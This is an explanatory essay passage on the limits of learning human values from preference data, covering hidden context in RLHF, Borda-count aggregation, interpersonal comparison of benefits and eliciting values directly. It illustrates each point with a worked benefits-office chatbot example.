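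Staff at the benefits office could resolve the missing answers by visiting every claimant whose answer was missing. Unlike the missing answers, a claimant's goals remain uncertain even when the record of his behaviour is complete, and any statement he makes about them is more behaviour to interpret. Even without the visits, the recorded answers limited the share of claimants in need to between 16% and 66%, whereas behaviour alone does not rule out any goal.

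### Hidden context and the Borda count

Even if a developer assumes that raters choose what they want, the raters may want different things for reasons that the dataset does not record. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for any information that affects people's feedback but that the reward model does not receive, such as the rater's identity, her mood or the standard she was applying.

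Suppose the benefits office's chatbot can give either a short answer or one that explains how to stop an eviction. The office asks claimants which they prefer but doesn't record their housing status. Just over half have stable housing and mildly prefer the short answer. The rest are at risk of eviction and strongly prefer the explanation.

| | Stable housing (51%) | At risk of eviction (49%) | All claimants |
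|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of x | 1 | 0 | 0.51 on average |
| Benefit of y | 0 | 10 | 4.9 on average |
| Share who choose x | 100% | 0% | 51% |

A reward model trained on these choices scores x slightly higher than y, although y's average benefit is almost ten times as large. If the office recorded housing and gave the model that column, the chatbot could give each group the answer that group prefers, for an average benefit of 0.51 + 4.9 = 5.41.

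Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning combines people's choices by a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a model that can give each option any score. When such a model fits the data as well as possible, the number of wins it predicts for each option equals the actual number:

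Σ 1 / (1 + e^−(score of a − score of b)) = Σ P(a chosen over b), summed over every other option b

The higher an option's score, the more wins it is predicted to have, so the scores rank the options in the same order as their Borda counts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

With two options, the Borda count is a majority vote, but with three its result can go against the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the people who get 1 from b get nothing from a.

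| Option | Benefit | Average benefit | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 60% of people, 0 to the rest | 6.0 | 60% |
| b | 3 to 90% of people, 1 to the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| c | 2 to everyone | 2.0 | 25% |

Option a has the highest average benefit, and 60% of people prefer it to b. But b has the highest Borda count because it beats c more often than a does. Without c, a would win. The ranking of two chatbot answers can therefore depend on which third answer a model happened to write.

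Raters who understood this could exploit it. If the 60% who like a best falsely chose c over b, b's share of wins would fall to 35% and a would come first. The dataset would then contain false preferences with nothing to mark them as false.

Unrecorded influences on raters' preferences are sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning ranks options by average benefit if these influences act like independent random noise of the same kind for every option. A rater's passing moods might meet this condition, but their housing situation does not, because it changes the benefit of an answer about eviction far more than that of most other answers.

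"Distributional Preference Learning: Understanding and Accounting for Hidden Context in RLHF" tests a way to detect hidden context. Its reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores, and a wide range suggests that people disagree for unrecorded reasons. The test used hh-rlhf, a dataset in which raters judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. GPT-3.5 relabeled a random half by the opposite standard so that the prompt would not reveal which standard applied. In one version of the model, recorded text explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone, 77% for harmlessness alone, and 53% when the labels were mixed. In another version, ranking answers by the low end of their range reduced how often the model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one, to 13% of test pairs compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model.

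A company could use this method to find prompts that need closer study. But it can't identify the missing fact, and it works only when raters disagree. If nobody at risk of eviction had rated the chatbot's answers, the remaining raters would have agreed on x.

### Comparing benefits between people

The averages of 0.51 and 4.9 make sense only if one point of benefit means the same for everyone. People's choices cannot establish this, because if someone always picks the answer she prefers, multiplying all her scores by ten changes none of her choices. If the office instead made everyone's scale run from 0 to 1, so that each person's favourite counted equally, x would win with an average of 0.51 to y's 0.49.

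The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that nobody can compare two people's satisfactions, because nobody can observe another person's mind. Most people would still accept that keeping a home matters more than avoiding a few extra sentences. A rough comparison of this kind is enough to support y, which has the higher average as long as it matters at least 1.05 times as much to the people at risk as x matters to the others.

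Choices carry some information about how strong preferences are if people with weak preferences sometimes pick the answer they like less. Under the formula that reward models use, a claimant who gains one point from x would choose it only 73% of the time, while one who gains ten points from y would almost always choose y. Overall, x would win only 37% of comparisons. But this signal fades as preferences grow stronger. If y were worth 3 points to those at risk instead of 10, x would win 40% of comparisons, almost the same share.

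The comparisons can still favor the option with the lower average benefit. If 70% of claimants had the mild preference for x and 30% had the strong preference for y, x would win 51% of comparisons even though its average benefit would be 0.7 and y's would be 3.0. Halpern and colleagues explain that comparisons can reliably identify the option with the highest average only if the chance of choosing an option rises linearly with its advantage.

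*Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves a limit on the loss when people choose in this noisy way. If everyone's benefits lie between 0 and 1, the best option's average benefit is at most

β × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

times that of the option with the highest Borda count, where β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. The chatbot example corresponds to a β of 10, so the best option could be up to ten times as good. In the 70–30 case, it is about 4.3 times as good. Some other voting rules have a better guarantee, but Halpern and colleagues report that when β is large, no rule based on one comparison per person can do better than about half this limit in every population.

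### Predicting values from other values

These calculations all concern options that people had a chance to compare. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that comparisons determine differences in reward only among the kinds of options they cover. Many values fall outside that range because the people who hold them never had a chance to act on them.

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that a learner can often predict unrecorded values. For example, most people have never had to flee a scorpion in their bedroom, but anyone can guess that they would rather not have one there, because they want to stay healthy. People value many things as means to other ends, so a learner that knows a person's ends and beliefs can work out the value of the means.

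If an outcome o matters to someone only through its effect on another outcome x, de Font-Reaulx calculates its value as

V(o) = [V(x) P(x | o) + V(not x) P(not x | o)] − [V(x) P(x | not o) + V(not x) P(not x | not o)]

where V is the value the person places on an outcome and P is the chance the person gives it. Suppose the benefits office has never offered to hold claimants' letters at its front desk, so nobody has been able to show that they want this. Let attending an appointment be worth 100 points to a claimant in unstable housing, and missing it 0. He expects to attend 20% of the time now and 80% of the time if the office holds his letters. The formula gives a value of 80 − 20 = 60 points, even though no record mentions the service.

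The method needs good information about the claimant's situation and beliefs. Without a housing column, a learner might use the overall attendance rate of 50% and value the service at 30 points for everyone. The service is worth twice that to people who move around, and less to people in stable housing, who already attend 80% of the time. The prediction also fails if the claimant wrongly believes that his letters arrive, because he would then see no use in the service. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a system should follow what people want or what they would want if their beliefs were accurate.

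The method has a more serious problem with values that are ends in themselves. Suppose ten of the 1,000 claimants follow a religious rule against dealing with money for a week after a death in the family. The office has never let anyone postpone an appointment, so the bereaved among them have come in anyway to avoid losing their benefits. A learner could predict their wish to postpone if the file recorded that they wanted to keep the rule. But keeping the rule isn't a means to money, health or any other recorded end, so the learner can't infer that they want to keep it from the rest of the file.

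De Font-Reaulx is therefore right that an unrecorded value can still be predictable. The argument is strongest for widely shared goals, such as avoiding a catastrophe, and weakest for a minority's distinctive commitments, which an auditor would worry most about missing.

### Supplying the assumptions people use to read one another

People constantly judge one another's goals, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers too, so people must rely on shared assumptions that do not come from observation alone. One such assumption might be that a drunk man's choices are poor evidence of what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and suggest giving them to learners. A learner that had them could dismiss the absurd explanations of the missed appointments.

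Knowing how a person reached a decision would also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice holds a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and suspect that his hand is stronger. Her call fits both explanations, but an observer could tell them apart if they could see whether she was calculating the odds or reading Bob's confidence. Asking raters to explain their choices would be a crude way to get similar information.

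Developers would still have to find the right assumptions. They could try to learn them from how people judge one another, but those judgements are also behaviour, and many sets of assumptions could explain them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites several attempts to model people's mistakes and notes that these models treat a person's decision habits as fixed, although people learn from experience. Developers could instead write the assumptions down, but they would have to decide whose to use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

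People generally know that nobody can choose an option that isn't on offer. In the mourning example, a learner that shared this assumption would not conclude from the bereaved claimants' attendance that they were happy to attend. It still would not discover the mourning rule, because a claimant without such a rule could have attended in the same way. If a bereaved claimant did stay away, members of her congregation would understand why, but staff who had never heard of the rule might call her careless, and a learner that used the staff's assumptions would make the same mistake.

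### Asking people directly

The simplest way to learn about the rule is to ask the claimants, which can also reveal how strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if people rate each option instead of comparing pairs, the usual method of fitting the ratings recovers the average benefit. In the chatbot example, honest ratings would favour y by 4.9 to 0.51. But claimants in stable housing could exaggerate and give the short answer, x, a 10 to get their way. If they all did, x would win by 5.1 to 4.9.

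Asking each person to make more than one choice can help show how preferences vary between people, without relying on a rating scale. Suppose half of all choices favour blunt answers and half favour gentle ones. With one choice per person, an analyst can't tell whether everyone is indifferent or whether the raters form two opposed camps. With two choices per person, about 25% of indifferent raters would choose blunt answers both times, compared with 50% of raters in a divided population. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences under certain conditions. The method works only if the dataset records which choices came from the same person.

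What people report about themselves depends partly on the questions they are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. If the office asked claimants only to rate its opening hours, staff and website, it could get an answer from everyone and still not learn about the mourning rule.

Deliberation, in which a group hears evidence and discusses a question before giving its views, can deal with false beliefs better than a questionnaire. De Font-Reaulx imagines a smoker who values smoking only because he thinks it barely affects his health. A system that learned from his choices would help him smoke. In a discussion, he could hear the evidence and decide for himself what he wanted. His views would then be better informed, but they would no longer represent the views of smokers who had not heard the evidence.

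A discussion group is also small. If the office invited 50 of its 1,000 claimants at random and all of them came, there would be about a 60% chance that the group included none of the ten who follow the mourning rule. The invitations would often fail to reach people in unstable housing, just as the appointment letters do. Someone who attended might not want to discuss her religion in front of strangers, and a confident speaker could persuade the group that people miss appointments because they are lazy.

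The office could invite more people from small groups, but it would first have to know which groups mattered. It could also let any claimant postpone an appointment without giving a reason. Claimants in mourning could then follow their rule without disclosing it, and their choices would enter the records for the first time. Staff would still have to ask some claimants why they postponed, because a recorded postponement could mean mourning, illness or a missed bus.
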